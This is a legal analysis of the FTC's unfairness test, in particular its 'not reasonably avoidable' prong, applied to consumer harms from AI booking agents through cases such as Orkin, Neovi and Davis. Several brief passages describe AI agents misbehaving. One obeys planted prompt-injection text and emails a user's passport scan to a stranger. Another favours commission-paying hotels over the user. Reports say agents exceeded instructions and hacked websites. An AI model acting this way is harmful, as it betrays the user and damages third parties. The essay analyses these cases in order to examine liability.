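# Can the "not reasonably avoidable" test in consumer law handle harms from AI agents?

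## The unfairness test and what an AI agent does

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices most consumer markets in the United States. Its broadest power comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice can be unfair even if it misleads no one. Under a three-part test in force since 1994, the FTC may call a practice unfair only if it causes substantial injury, consumers could not reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits of the practice do not outweigh the injury.

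The avoidability part assumes that a person can see a risk and choose to avoid it. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal the user has set. The assumption fits agents poorly because people use them largely so that they can stop watching.

### The three parts of the test

Congress wrote the test as a limit on the Federal Trade Commission's authority, not as a list of forbidden acts. Under Section 5(n) of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. 45(n)), the Commission cannot declare a practice unfair unless it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. The injury must also be "not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves", and any "countervailing benefits" to them or to competition must be too small to outweigh it. The Commission may treat established public policies as evidence of unfairness, but not as a primary basis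 for finding it.

Most of the meaning of these phrases comes from a policy statement that the FTC (1980) sent to two senators. Substantial injury usually means lost money, though unwarranted risks to health and safety also count. Trivial or speculative harm does not count, and emotional distress ordinarily does not either. A small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. In 1980, for example, the pest-control company Orkin raised the annual fee on 207,000 contracts that promised lifetime termite protection at a fixed price. According to Beales, a former director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, each customer lost about seven dollars a year while Orkin took in more than $7.5 million, and the Commission found the practice unfair.

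Countervailing benefits are the gains to consumers or competition that the Commission weighs against the injury. For example, a seller who leaves out complex technical data makes products harder to compare, but may also be able to charge less. The Commission also considers the burdens a remedy would impose, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate. If a safeguard would make every agent much slower, that would count against requiring it.

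An injury is reasonably avoidable if consumers had reason to anticipate it and a practicable way to prevent or repair it. Preventing the injury is called anticipatory avoidance, and repairing it afterwards, such as by getting a refund, is called subsequent mitigation. The leading court decisions concern how much of either a business can expect from its customers.

All three parts of the test apply to "the practice", the specific conduct that the Commission alleges is unfair, so the result can depend heavily on how the Commission describes that conduct. It could describe the practice as offering a travel-booking agent, or more narrowly as letting that agent buy nonrefundable tickets without asking the user first. The narrower practice has smaller benefits, and users have different ways to avoid the harm.

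### Where the test came from

Congress banned unfair or deceptive practices in 1938, and for a quarter of a century the Commission made little effort to tell the two apart. It first defined unfairness separately in 1964, when it issued a rule on cigarette advertising. It named three factors:

- whether a practice offends established public policy;
- whether it is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous;
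- whether it causes substantial injury to consumers, or to competitors or other businesspeople.

None of those factors concerned whether consumers could have avoided the harm. The Supreme Court quoted them with apparent approval in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson* (1972), and the Commission came to treat any one of them as enough to make a practice unfair.

A series of ambitious rulemakings followed. The most notorious was a 1978 plan for children's advertising. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes it as a limit on television ads for sugary foods during children's programs, while Beales describes it as an attempt to ban all advertising directed to children. The Washington Post's editorial board mocked the agency as a "national nanny". Congress restricted the use of unfairness in advertising rules and at one point withheld the agency's funding, which shut it down for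 several days. Congress then did not reauthorize the FTC for fourteen years.

Former officials tell much of this history as a warning. Beales and Muris (2016), in *FTC Consumer Protection at 100*, call the 1970s a "disastrous decade" in which the FTC tried to become the second most powerful legislature in Washington. Beales is not neutral, since he argues for the narrower test that replaced the old one. But Hobbs (2004), who worked at the agency from 1967 to 1973, when the expansion was getting under way, takes a similar view in *Antitrust and Consumer Protection*. He thinks the 1964 factors lacked rigor and led to overreach, though he sees the mistakes as lessons rather than a reason to give up on unfairness.

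The Commission answered with the policy statement of December 17, 1980, which all five commissioners signed. They made consumer injury the main question and divided it into the three parts still used today. They dropped immoral or unscrupulous conduct as a separate ground, noting that the Commission had never relied on it alone. They still allowed a finding based on public policy alone, where the policy was clear enough. The Commission moved away from that position in a 1982 letter to two other senators, and Congress ruled it out when it enacted Section 5(n) on August 26, 1994.

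### Why avoidability is part of the test

The commissioners explained in 1980 that they expected markets normally to correct themselves, because consumers survey the alternatives, choose the most desirable and avoid the rest. They did not want to second-guess those choices, so the Commission would step in only where a seller "unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to free consumer decisions.

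In each of their examples of an obstacle, sellers took away a buyer's ordinary defense in a market, which is to walk away. Some sellers withhold price or performance data that buyers need to make comparisons. Salesmen for one furnace company took home furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy parts or services. Other sellers promoted fraudulent cures to people seriously ill with cancer.

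Beales argues that the avoidability part of the test also stops the Commission from banning products like fast food and fast cars on the ground that they do more harm than good, because informed people choose them. He thinks unwise choices call for consumer education, not law enforcement. Critics of the consumer-choice rationale doubt that people choose as freely as he assumes.

The commissioners conceded in a footnote that in some senses "any injury can be avoided". A consumer could hire independent experts to test every product in advance, or sue for damages afterwards, but the commissioners wrote that these courses may be too expensive to be practicable. Whether a consumer could "reasonably" have avoided an injury therefore depends heavily on how much avoiding it would have cost.

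That concession matters for AI agents because a user can always avoid the harm an agent does, by checking every step it takes or by not using it at all. Either option takes the time and attention that the user wanted the agent to save. Whether that is too much to expect of users is an open question, but the footnote at least rules out the argument that users could have avoided the injury simply because they could have done the job by hand.

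### The same silence under deception and under unfairness

Deception has its own test. The FTC (1983) asks whether a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, and whether it is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. The Commission does not have to weigh benefits or ask separately whether consumers could have protected themselves. Beales explains this as a shortcut, since material falsehoods almost never have benefits worth counting and people cannot avoid the consequences of a choice when the seller has misled them about what those are.

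The Commission's 1984 decision in *International Harvester* shows that conduct can be unfair without being deceptive. The company sold tractors with a rare defect called fuel geysering, in which fuel could burst from the tank and explode, and it did not disclose the danger to buyers. An administrative law judge found the silence both deceptive and unfair, but the Commission found it unfair but not deceptive.

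The company's silence was deceptive if it made anything the company had conveyed untrue. Selling a tractor implies that it is fit for use. Because the accident rate was below 0.001 percent, the Commission held that the tractors were fit for use and that nobody had been deceived.

The Commission asked different questions under the unfairness test. Accidents were rare, but the injuries were substantial. A warning would have cost the company very little. Buyers had no other way to learn about the risk, so they could not reasonably avoid it. Beales notes that there would have been no violation if buyers had had enough information to avoid it.

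Many failures of AI agents probably resemble the tractor's. The provider promises nothing false, and the agent works well nearly all the time but does serious damage in a rare case. Unfairness is more likely than deception to fit such a case, and the Commission then has to prove that users could not reasonably have avoided the damage. If a provider instead promises the lowest price and then favors hotels that pay it, the Commission can treat that as deception and need not consider avoidability.

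### Who applies the test

An FTC case can begin with a complaint and a hearing and end with an order to stop the practice, which a federal court of appeals can review. Civil penalties apply mainly to businesses that violate such an order or knowingly break an FTC rule. Congress exempted banks and air carriers, among others, from the Commission's power under Section 5. The Commission and the Attorney General enforce Section 5, which does not itself give private persons a right to sue.

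The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applies a nearly identical test to consumer financial products and services. Its version, in *Prohibiting unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts or practices* (2024), 12 U.S.C. 5531, requires an injury "not reasonably avoidable by consumers", without the word "themselves". The missing word might matter if a company argues that the consumer's own AI agent could have avoided the harm. The Bureau can also act against "abusive" practices, a separate category that includes taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on a company to act in the consumer's interests.

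States have their own consumer laws, and private individuals can often sue under them. Carter (2018), in *Consumer Protection in the States*, surveyed all fifty states for the National Consumer Law Center. She found that every state let consumers go to court in some form, but that seven had no broad ban on unfairness and several more had one that consumers could not enforce. Seven states also made consumers prove something beyond their own loss, such as that the business frequently cheats people, which would be hard to show from one bad booking.

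The survey is partly out of date. At the time of the survey, New York's main consumer statute banned only deceptive practices. In December 2025 the governor signed a law that also bans unfair and abusive ones, though only the state's attorney general can enforce the addition, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reported in *New York Expands Consumer Protection Law Giving the AG Broader Powers* (2026).

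### What an AI agent does

Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent keeps working toward the user's goal. The software around the model gives it that goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a payment form or an email account. The model produces a plan and a request to use one of the tools. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next request based on that result. This loop may repeat dozens or hundreds of times before the model reports that it has finished.

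Permissions and approval prompts limit the loop. Permissions determine which accounts and files the agent can reach and how much money it can spend. Approval prompts require the user's consent before the agent takes a particular action, such as paying. Providers differ in how many prompts they show and for which actions, and users can often switch some off.

Suppose a user gives an agent a payment card and access to email, and tells it to "find me a cheap week in Lisbon in May and book it". The agent might search the user's messages for dates when the user is free, query several airlines, compare hotels, fill in passenger details and pay. The instruction leaves open which week, which airport, what kind of hotel and what would justify paying more, so the agent makes these choices.

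In 1980, the commissioners expected consumers to survey alternatives and reject the bad ones themselves. Here the user has delegated that task to the agent. The user still made one choice in the market, to use this agent, but the agent made the later choices that caused the harm.

The transaction can involve or affect several parties. The developer trains the underlying model. The provider offers the agent to users and may be the same company as the developer. Merchants, such as the airline and the hotel, sell what the agent buys. The user gives the agent its task. A bystander is a person or business harmed by an agent they never used.

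The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Those companies and others had disclosed that their agents went beyond human instructions and hacked outside websites. The agency declined to comment further, so its legal theory is not public.

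In 2024, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented when the agency penalized Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews. He objected that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury, and that the agency was punishing a developer for what other people might do with a general-purpose tool. By September 2026 he was stressing company responsibility. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports him arguing that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. That argument is easy to apply when a company's own staff give the agent its task, but in the Lisbon case the consumer gave the instruction.

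### Four ways the Lisbon trip could go wrong

(a) The agent buys a nonrefundable flight on the wrong date. This is the clearest injury of the four, since the user has lost money and knows it. The provider will argue that anyone who gives an agent a payment card can expect occasional mistakes, and that the user could have asked to see the ticket before the agent paid. Nonrefundable fares are often the cheapest, so the user's instruction to find a "cheap" flight made a nonrefundable purchase more likely.

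(b) The agent books a suitable trip in the right week, but the user overpays because the agent favors hotels that pay its provider commissions. The user may never find out. The overcharge might be small, but the Orkin case shows that small sums add up to substantial injury across enough customers. In *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*, the Consumer Federation of America raises a related concern about surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set what each customer pays. It warns that agents get "more data, more trust, more access, and even less responsibility".

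(c) A hotel's web page contains planted text telling any agent that reads it to send the guest's passport scan to a certain address. The agent finds the scan in the user's email and sends it to a stranger. This is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a page, message or file as an instruction. It can work because the model receives both the user's request and the page's contents as text. The stranger is the obvious wrongdoer, but the FTC could also examine the provider's practice, such as letting an agent that reads unknown web pages send private documents without an approval prompt. A user who wanted to sue under state law could face another obstacle, because Carter counted twenty-one states that denied consumers a suit under these statutes for an intangible injury such as invasion of privacy.

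(d) The agent repeatedly checks every week in May for every type of room, and the load knocks out a small hotel's booking system. The user gets a good trip and notices nothing, but the hotel loses a weekend of reservations. The hotel never chose the agent, agreed to any terms or saw an approval prompt, so it is odd to ask whether it made a poor choice in the market. Its loss may also fall outside the test. The injury factor of 1964 covered harm to "other businessmen", but Congress mentioned only consumers in Section 5(n). More recently, New York's legislature adopted a definition of unfairness that at first counted substantial injury to persons other than consumers. According to Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment*, a later amendment deleted that language to keep the state's definition in line with Section 5.

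## How courts decide whether an injury was reasonably avoidable

Congress did not define "reasonably" in Section 5(n), so the FTC and the courts have had to decide how much effort to expect of consumers. Most of the law comes from four federal appeals court decisions. In the first two, from 1985 and 1988, the judges applied the three-part test from the FTC's 1980 policy statement before Congress had enacted that test. Businesses lost the first three cases. In the fourth, a bank won against a man who had ticked a box without reading the terms. Providers of AI agents would probably cite that decision most.

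### Loan clauses that borrowers could not shop around

In 1984 the FTC banned several clauses that lenders wrote into consumer loan contracts, and lenders challenged two of the bans. One covered security interests in household goods, which let a lender seize furniture, clothing and kitchenware that the borrower already owned if the borrower stopped paying. The other covered most wage assignments, which let a lender collect some or all of the borrower's pay directly from the employer. Lenders could do either without a court order.

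Lenders rarely seized the goods, which had little resale value. According to the FTC, they used the clauses mainly as a "psychological lever". Training manuals at some finance companies taught a tactic called "chase and recheck", in which an employee visited the borrower's home to "check" the furniture and make the borrower anxious. Frightened borrowers agreed to expensive refinancing or gave up valid legal defenses.

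In *American Financial Services Association v. Federal Trade Commission*, the lenders' trade association argued that borrowers had chosen these loans for themselves. It asked the court to limit unfairness to cases where sellers deceive buyers, coerce them or withhold important information. Judge Wald (1985), writing for two of the three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel, refused. She held that the FTC may also act when a seller exploits an existing obstacle to consumer choice, and she accepted the FTC's two reasons for thinking that consumer choice had failed here.

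One reason was that borrowers were not, "as a practical matter, able to shop and bargain" over the clauses. Lenders offered printed forms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and those of the same type in the same area often used nearly identical forms. The clauses were in fine print and technical language. A borrower who asked what would happen after a default risked making the lender wary, and some lenders would not hand over the contract until the borrower seemed ready to sign. Lenders also had little reason to compete by offering milder clauses. A lender that advertised them would have paid to explain them, which would also have benefited its rivals, and would have attracted the borrowers most likely to default.

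The other reason was that "default is ordinarily the product of forces beyond a debtor's control", such as a lost job, an illness or a divorce. Borrowers did not expect to default, so they concentrated on the interest rate and payments, and Wald thought this quite reasonable. The trade association replied that many people suffer such misfortunes without defaulting, so those who defaulted could have planned better. The FTC had answered that "no reasonable level of precautions can eliminate the risk", and the court agreed.

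The FTC had also considered letting lenders keep the clauses if the lenders explained them in plain English. It decided that an explanation would not give borrowers a reason to study a clause they never expected to matter. So even clear disclosure does not always make an injury avoidable.

Judge Tamm dissented, and some of his objections are strong. Almost 90 percent of the contracts listed the goods at stake. The FTC had itself found that borrowers generally understood the consequences of default, and that more information would not change their decisions. In his view, these borrowers lacked only good credit, which was no more a market failure than a risky driver's higher insurance premium. He also pointed out that 25 to 30 percent of defaulting borrowers had defaulted for reasons within their control. Finally, he pointed out an inconsistency in the FTC's reasoning. The FTC treated default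 as involuntary when it asked whether borrowers could avoid the injury, but the injury it counted included borrowers choosing to default on one loan to protect their furniture from another lender.

Wald had to decide only whether the FTC's findings were reasonable and supported by enough evidence, not whether they were right. She relied partly on *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so courts today would probably be more skeptical if the FTC stretched the meaning of "reasonably avoidable". Even Wald agreed that the FTC could not intervene "at will" just because it thought consumers should get a better deal.

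Her reasoning also applies to AI companies' standard terms. If every major provider disclaimed its agent's mistakes in similar language, the Lisbon user could argue that no better contract was available. That argument would be weaker if some providers reimbursed mistaken bookings and advertised that they did.

### Avoiding an injury beforehand and repairing it afterwards

The distinction between anticipatory avoidance and subsequent mitigation comes mainly from the termite case, in which Orkin raised the fixed annual fee on 207,000 lifetime contracts. The customers had signed printed forms between 1966 and 1975, and Orkin raised their fees by 40 percent or to $25, whichever was greater. In a memorandum written beforehand, Orkin's president weighed about $2.3 million in extra income against the risks of lawsuits, complaints and trouble with state regulators. Orkin chose his option to "Raise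 and handle exceptions" rather than another, which was to ask customers to pay more voluntarily.

In *Orkin Exterminating Company Inc v. Federal Trade Commission* (1988), the Eleventh Circuit upheld the FTC's order to restore the old fees. Judge Clark, writing for the court, adopted the Commission's rule that consumers can avoid an injury in advance when they have both "reason to anticipate the impending harm" and a way to prevent it, and can reduce the damage later "if they are aware of potential avenues toward that end". The Commission had found that neither was "reasonably possible" for Orkin's customers.

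Customers had no reason to anticipate the increase. The contracts allowed Orkin to adjust the fee if the owner altered the building's structure and listed no other ground for an increase, so reading them closely would have made a customer less likely to expect one.

Orkin's main argument that customers could repair the injury was that it had an "accommodation program" for those who objected. At first, Orkin told its branch managers to defend the increase to anyone who complained. If a customer claimed to have a 1968 pamphlet promising that the fee "never increases", staff were to ask the customer to read the passage aloud and, if the wording matched, blame a computer mistake and send a corrected bill. Orkin later widened the program, and by August 1984 it had restored the old fee for about 21,500 people. It had raised the fees of about 143,000 others. Clark agreed that the program gave customers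 no "real opportunity to mitigate their injuries" because Orkin did not tell them about it unless they complained.

Orkin also argued that customers could have switched to a competitor. Some competitors testified that they would take over the contracts at the old fees, but the sample contracts they supplied allowed increases after five or six years, so a customer who switched would have lost the promise that made the Orkin contract valuable. Finding a reliable firm and signing a new agreement would also have taken time and effort. The administrative law judge who first heard the case also found it implausible that competitors would serve the same customers for less, since Orkin claimed to be losing money on these contracts even after the increase (FTC, *In the Matter of Orkin Exterminating Company, Inc*, 1986).

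The decision matters for a provider that plans to refund users for an agent's mistakes. If the Lisbon provider refunds a wrong ticket only when a user complains repeatedly, and never tells other users that refunds exist, its program is roughly the same as Orkin's. Good intentions would not be a defense either. Orkin said it had relied on its lawyers' advice, but Clark held that this was irrelevant because the unfairness test concerns the injury to consumers, not the company's state of mind.

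### Checks drawn on other people's accounts

From 2000 to 2006, a website called Qchex let people create checks online. A user registered with a name and an email address, then entered a bank account number, a routing number, and a payee. Qchex produced a valid-looking check that needed no signature, and either emailed it to the recipient or had it printed and mailed. For most of that time, Qchex did not verify that users controlled the accounts they entered. The numbers were easy to obtain, so thieves used the site to write checks on other people's accounts.

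Over six years, the check-writing site Qchex froze more than 13,750 user accounts for fraud. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 checks worth more than $402 million, over half the value of all checks drawn through the site. The FTC was among the victims. In 2005 Qchex began depositing a few cents in a new user's bank account and asking the user to report the amount. But a user who verified one bank account this way could then draw on others, and the procedure did not cover emailed checks.

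In *FTC v. Neovi, Inc.* (2010), the Ninth Circuit upheld the FTC's victory against Neovi, the company behind Qchex. To decide whether an injury was reasonably avoidable, Judge McKeown wrote, "courts look to whether the consumers had a free and informed choice", a formula that later courts have repeated. Many of the victims had no choice, since a stranger had typed in their account numbers. Others made a choice without knowing the facts. One woman received a $4,000 Qchex check as a supposed gift from a man she had met online. At his suggestion, she wired $3,000 of it to a friend of his in Nigeria. The check was worthless, and she had to bear the loss.

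Qchex argued mainly that victims could contact their banks and recover the money once they discovered an unauthorized payment. McKeown adopted the trial judge's answer. Some people probably never noticed the withdrawals. For those who did, reimbursement took "a substantial investment of time, trouble, aggravation, and money", and Qchex's lack of cooperation made it harder. Victims also had to do without their money in the meantime. The trial judge concluded that even customers whose banks eventually repaid everything had suffered injuries "that could not be fully mitigated".

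That reasoning would help the Lisbon user who gets a refund for the wrong ticket after weeks of calls to the airline. The provider could not end the inquiry by showing that the card company refunded the fare. The user would still have to show that the remaining loss was substantial, and a few hours on the phone might not qualify unless many users had lost a similar amount of time.

Qchex also disputed causation. Section 5(n) applies only to a practice that "causes or is likely to cause" the injury, and Qchex argued that its users had created the checks, because "without user input nothing, and certainly not a check" could come out of its system. McKeown replied that, on this logic, a publisher does not create books because it cannot print them without an author. The same logic would imply that nobody created the checks, since users could not make them without Qchex's software.

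She wrote that Qchex had shown, at most, that both it and its users contributed, and that "a single violation of the Act may have more than one perpetrator". It also did not matter that thieves might have harmed the same people by other means. She said Qchex was liable for its own conduct in creating and delivering checks it had not verified, not for helping someone else break the law.

A provider might raise a similar defense in two of the Lisbon examples. When the agent buys the wrong ticket, the provider could say that nothing would have happened without the user's instruction. When the agent sends the passport scan to a stranger, the provider could blame whoever planted the text. After *Neovi*, neither defense is enough by itself, because a company can cause an injury jointly with other people.

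A provider whose agent fails in a way nobody had seen before would have a much better argument than Qchex had. McKeown wrote that a company can be responsible for contributing to other people's schemes if the injury was "a predictable consequence" of what the company did. She did not require proof that the company actually knew of the harm, but Qchex had received thousands of complaints, and its president testified that the company had expected fraud from the beginning.

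### A card fee in terms that the customer did not read

In 2007, Gary Davis saw a newspaper advertisement for a Best Buy credit card issued by HSBC. It offered $25 in reward certificates with the first purchase and said that "other restrictions may apply", but it did not mention an annual fee. Davis applied online and came to a page with a large bold heading, "Terms and Conditions", above a scrolling box with an instruction to read the notice carefully. Only the beginning of the text was visible, and it introduced a privacy statement. The annual fee appeared near the end. Davis ticked a box to say he agreed and finished the application, apparently without scrolling down.

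The card came with seven brochures, and he learned from one of them that the annual fee was $59. He asked HSBC to waive it, and the bank refused. Under the card agreement, he could have gotten a full refund of the fee by closing the unused account within 90 days, but he didn't because he thought closing it would hurt his credit score. He never activated the card but paid the fee for five years.

Private individuals cannot sue under Section 5, so Davis sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over business practices that violate other laws. He relied on a federal regulation that barred national banks from unfair practices as Section 5 defines them. A federal trial judge dismissed his case before trial, and he appealed. Judge Nelson (2012), in *Gary Davis v. HSBC Bank Nevada, N.A*, affirmed the dismissal for the Ninth Circuit, relying on both *Orkin* and *Neovi*.

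Nelson found that Davis could have avoided the fee either before he finished applying or after the card arrived. The phrase "other restrictions may apply" would have led a reasonable consumer to look at the terms, and the disclaimer and terms together gave him "reason to anticipate" a fee. He also had "the means to avoid" it, because he had to tick the box before he could finish the application and could have abandoned it instead. After the card arrived, he could have canceled for a full refund. His worry about his credit score did not change the result. Nelson wrote that the issue was whether canceling was "reasonably possible", not whether it was "convenient or costless".

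*Davis* is harder on consumers than *Neovi*, in which the same court counted time, trouble and aggravation as reasons why reimbursement was inadequate. The facts explain most of the difference. HSBC had promised a full refund in writing, and to get it Davis only had to close an account he was not using. The Qchex victims had to persuade a bank that a check was fraudulent, and they could not undo the time they had gone without their money. In a case about an AI agent, the provider would quote Nelson's phrase from *Davis*, the user would quote McKeown's from *Neovi*, and the judge would have to decide which facts were closer.

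Federal lending law requires card companies to disclose annual fees in applications in a set format. Nelson held that because HSBC had followed that format, Davis could not challenge the application page under California's statute. Her unfairness ruling therefore covers only whether an advertisement that left out the fee was unfair when a compliant disclosure came a few clicks later. No comparable federal format exists for telling users what an AI agent might do with their money.

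### The four questions

No judge in these cases set out the test as a list, but together the opinions yield four questions:

1. **Did consumers have reason to anticipate the injury?** *Orkin* and *Davis* both require "reason to anticipate the impending harm".
2. **Did they have a means to avoid it?** Davis could abandon his application. The people whose account numbers thieves had typed into Qchex could do nothing.
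3. **Was the means practicable?** In *American Financial Services* the borrowers could not, "as a practical matter", shop and bargain over the clauses.
4. **Could they repair the harm afterwards?** Nelson asked whether consumers were "aware of, and are reasonably capable of pursuing" a way to do so.

A consumer can avoid an injury in advance only if the answer to all of the first three questions is yes. The fourth question is whether the consumer could have undone the injury later. In both *Orkin* and *Davis*, the judges joined avoiding and undoing with "or", so the FTC has to rule out both, and a business can defeat an unfairness claim by showing that consumers could have done either.

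| Case | What decided it | Reasonably avoidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Loan clauses (1985) | Practicability: borrowers could not realistically compare the clauses, negotiate them or rule out a default | No |
| Termite fees (1988) | Anticipation and repair: nothing in the contracts hinted at an increase, and Orkin told only complainers about exceptions | No |
| Unverified checks (2010) | Repair: some victims never noticed, and reimbursement cost the others time and money | No |
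| Card fee (2012) | All four: the customer could have read about the fee, stopped applying or canceled for a refund | Yes |

In the three cases that the FTC won, the judges considered consumers as a group. About 21,500 Orkin customers got their old fee back, but that did not make the injury avoidable for everyone else. Some borrowers could no doubt have found a better loan, but the FTC still won that case. Davis wanted to represent other cardholders, but his case ended before trial, and the court relied heavily on what he personally had failed to do. An individual who sues under state law over one bad booking by an AI agent may face the same scrutiny, whereas the FTC would ask what ordinary users of the agent could have done.

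### How far consumers must read the terms

Davis had also sued for fraud, and on that claim Nelson cited a rule from California's courts that "it is not reasonable to fail to read a contract before signing it". The rule concerns whether someone who says a business misled him was entitled to rely on what he had heard. It is not a Section 5 rule, although Nelson's unfairness ruling is consistent with it.

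The other cases show why courts don't always expect consumers to read terms, or why reading doesn't always help. Orkin's customers would have learned nothing about the increase from their contracts. The borrowers in *American Financial Services* could have read the seizure clause, but seizure seemed remote when they signed, and similar lenders nearby used much the same clause. Davis would have learned about a definite charge for an ordinary credit card feature, and he could have walked away at no cost. *International Harvester*, in a passage that Clark quoted, adds that people must also "understand the necessity of actually taking those steps". Courts seem to expect consumers to read terms when something prompts them to look, the terms would reveal the particular harm, and they can still refuse.

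Suppose the Lisbon provider's terms include a warning that the agent "may make mistakes" and that users should check important bookings. The provider would compare this warning to "other restrictions may apply" and argue that it gave the user reason to anticipate a wrong ticket. But Davis could have found the fee by scrolling down, whereas the Lisbon user could read all the terms without learning that the agent would choose the wrong date. The provider would have a stronger argument if its terms stated plainly that the agent buys nonrefundable tickets without asking first, and if the user could switch that off.

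## Whether users can foresee what an agent will do

Almost everyone who uses an AI agent knows that it can make mistakes but cannot predict which ones. Consumers can avoid an injury beforehand only if they have reason to anticipate it. None of the four leading court decisions had to decide how specific that anticipation must be for a product that can fail in thousands of ways.

### How much a user has to know

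Before handing over the payment card, the Lisbon user might know that agents make mistakes, that they sometimes book the wrong dates, or even that this agent will book May 12 instead of May 19. No court would require the user to predict the exact error. The dispute is whether, for the error to count as foreseeable, the user must know that agents sometimes book the wrong dates or only that they make mistakes.

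A provider would argue that general knowledge of the risk is enough, because the user could have declined to delegate. Beales states the principle behind this argument, which is that if consumers could have chosen differently and did not, "the Commission should respect that choice". Drivers cannot foresee a particular crash, but they know enough about crashes to decide whether to drive and how much insurance to buy. On this view, people who know roughly how often things go wrong, and how badly, can decide whether a risk is worth taking even if they don't know how the harm will happen.

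The user would answer that knowledge counts only if a person can act on it. Someone who knows only that agents make mistakes can take no precaution except doing the job by hand, and under the footnote to the 1980 policy statement, that option is not a complete answer. The FTC won *American Financial Services* even though the borrowers knew that people sometimes default and could have declined to borrow.

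The user's argument goes too far if it strictly requires specific knowledge. Accidents usually surprise people, so nearly every accident would count as unavoidable, and only the other two parts of the test would limit which harms qualify. The provider's argument about odds is better than its argument about declining to delegate, but it depends on users having some idea of the odds. Drivers can judge their risk from accident statistics and insurance prices, but a person trying a new booking agent may have no idea whether it gets one trip in ten wrong or one in ten thousand.

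### Farmers who knew to leave the cap on

The FTC faced a version of this problem in *International Harvester* (*Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, 1984), a case about tractors that could spray burning fuel. According to the opinion, the fuel tank sat just above and behind the engine, and gasoline starts to boil at about 95 degrees Fahrenheit. In a closed tank, rising pressure kept the fuel from boiling as it grew hotter. When a farmer loosened the cap, the pressure dropped and the fuel boiled all at once. In one of the company's tests, the geyser rose twenty feet and the tank lost seven gallons.

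Harvester had made about 1.3 million gasoline tractors since 1939. The record included more than 90 geysering incidents. Twelve of them caused significant burns, and one of the people burned died. The company knew about the problem for seventeen years before writing to its customers directly.

Farmers could have prevented every one of these accidents by keeping the cap tightly closed while the engine was running or hot. From 1963, the manuals for new tractors included an instruction not to remove it. Harvester therefore argued that the injuries were avoidable. Its argument appears stronger than an agent provider's would be, because the precaution was fully effective, free and written in the manuals.

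The Commission rejected the argument, though it assumed the manuals had reached the farmers. In a passage the *Orkin* court later quoted, it held that people must understand why a precaution is necessary as well as what to do. Farmers may have known that loosening the cap was "generally a poor practice", but they did not know "the full consequences that might follow from it". They knew to keep flames away from the tank and felt able to do so. One farmer had removed gas caps "many, many" times without trouble.

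Farmers also had reasons to open the cap. Some older models had no fuel gauge. Excess pressure could make the engine sputter or stall, as a nearly empty tank would, so it was natural to look inside. Even some of Harvester's engineers did not believe in the hazard. One with forty years' experience around tractors said in 1979 that he could not conceive of a fuel geyser, and the administrative law judge asked how farmers could be expected to know better.

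The decision is the best authority for the user's side. Under it, a general sense of danger and a correct instruction are not enough to make harm reasonably avoidable if people do not know what the instruction protects them from. An agent's user often has less information than the farmers had, because the statement "agents make mistakes" comes with no instruction.

But Harvester knew of the one hazard it had to disclose, while the provider of an agent may be as surprised by a particular failure as the user is. The Commission was also wary of requiring endless disclosures. It noted that there were "literally dozens of ways" to get hurt on a tractor, and that disclaimers would crowd out the rest of an advertisement if sellers had to mention everything. It would usually require sellers to disclose only significant hidden safety hazards and facts bearing on a product's fitness for its intended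 use. A provider could not list everything its agent might do wrong, but it could list the kinds of error it knows from its own records to be common or expensive. A tendency to book wrong dates, for example, surely bears on whether a booking agent is fit for use.

### Overdraft fees that customers could not predict

Bank customers know they may pay a fee if they spend more than is in their account. For years, many could not tell which purchases would trigger the fee, because that depended on the order in which the bank processed them.

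McKeown (2012), in *Gutierrez v. Wells Fargo*, explains how the order in which a bank subtracts purchases changes the number of overdraft fees. Suppose a customer with $100 uses a debit card to buy ten small items totaling $99, and then one item costing $100. If the bank subtracts the purchases in the order the customer made them, only the last one overdraws the account. If it starts with the largest, the $100 purchase empties the account and the ten small ones each cause an overdraft. The account is overdrawn by $99 either way, but the customer pays ten fees instead of one. Wells Fargo switched to the largest-first method in California in 2001. One customer who overspent by $120 paid $506 in fees.

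The trial judge found that the bank's sole purpose was to collect more fees, and ordered it to repay $203 million. The Ninth Circuit set that order aside because federal banking law overrode California's unfairness rule on this point, but let a claim over misleading statements continue. *Gutierrez* therefore provides useful facts but does not decide what customers could reasonably avoid under Section 5.

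The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did address that question, under its own nearly identical test. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-06* (2022) concerned fees on purchases that customers would not reasonably expect to overdraw their accounts. For example, a customer with $50 buys $30 of groceries, and the bank approves the purchase. Before the bank settles it, a $40 automatic payment goes through, and the groceries then overdraw the account. Even customers who watched their balance closely could be charged such fees. The Bureau considered the fees likely to be unfair, even if the bank had disclosed its processing methods, because those methods were "unintelligible for many consumers" and outside their control.

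The Bureau also answered an objection much like the provider's. Banks need a customer's consent before they charge overdraft fees on one-time debit card purchases. In a footnote, the Bureau wrote that this consent did not mean the customer intended to use the service for a purchase that the account seemed able to cover. By the same reasoning, agreeing to use an agent that sometimes errs does not mean that a person foresaw a particular error.

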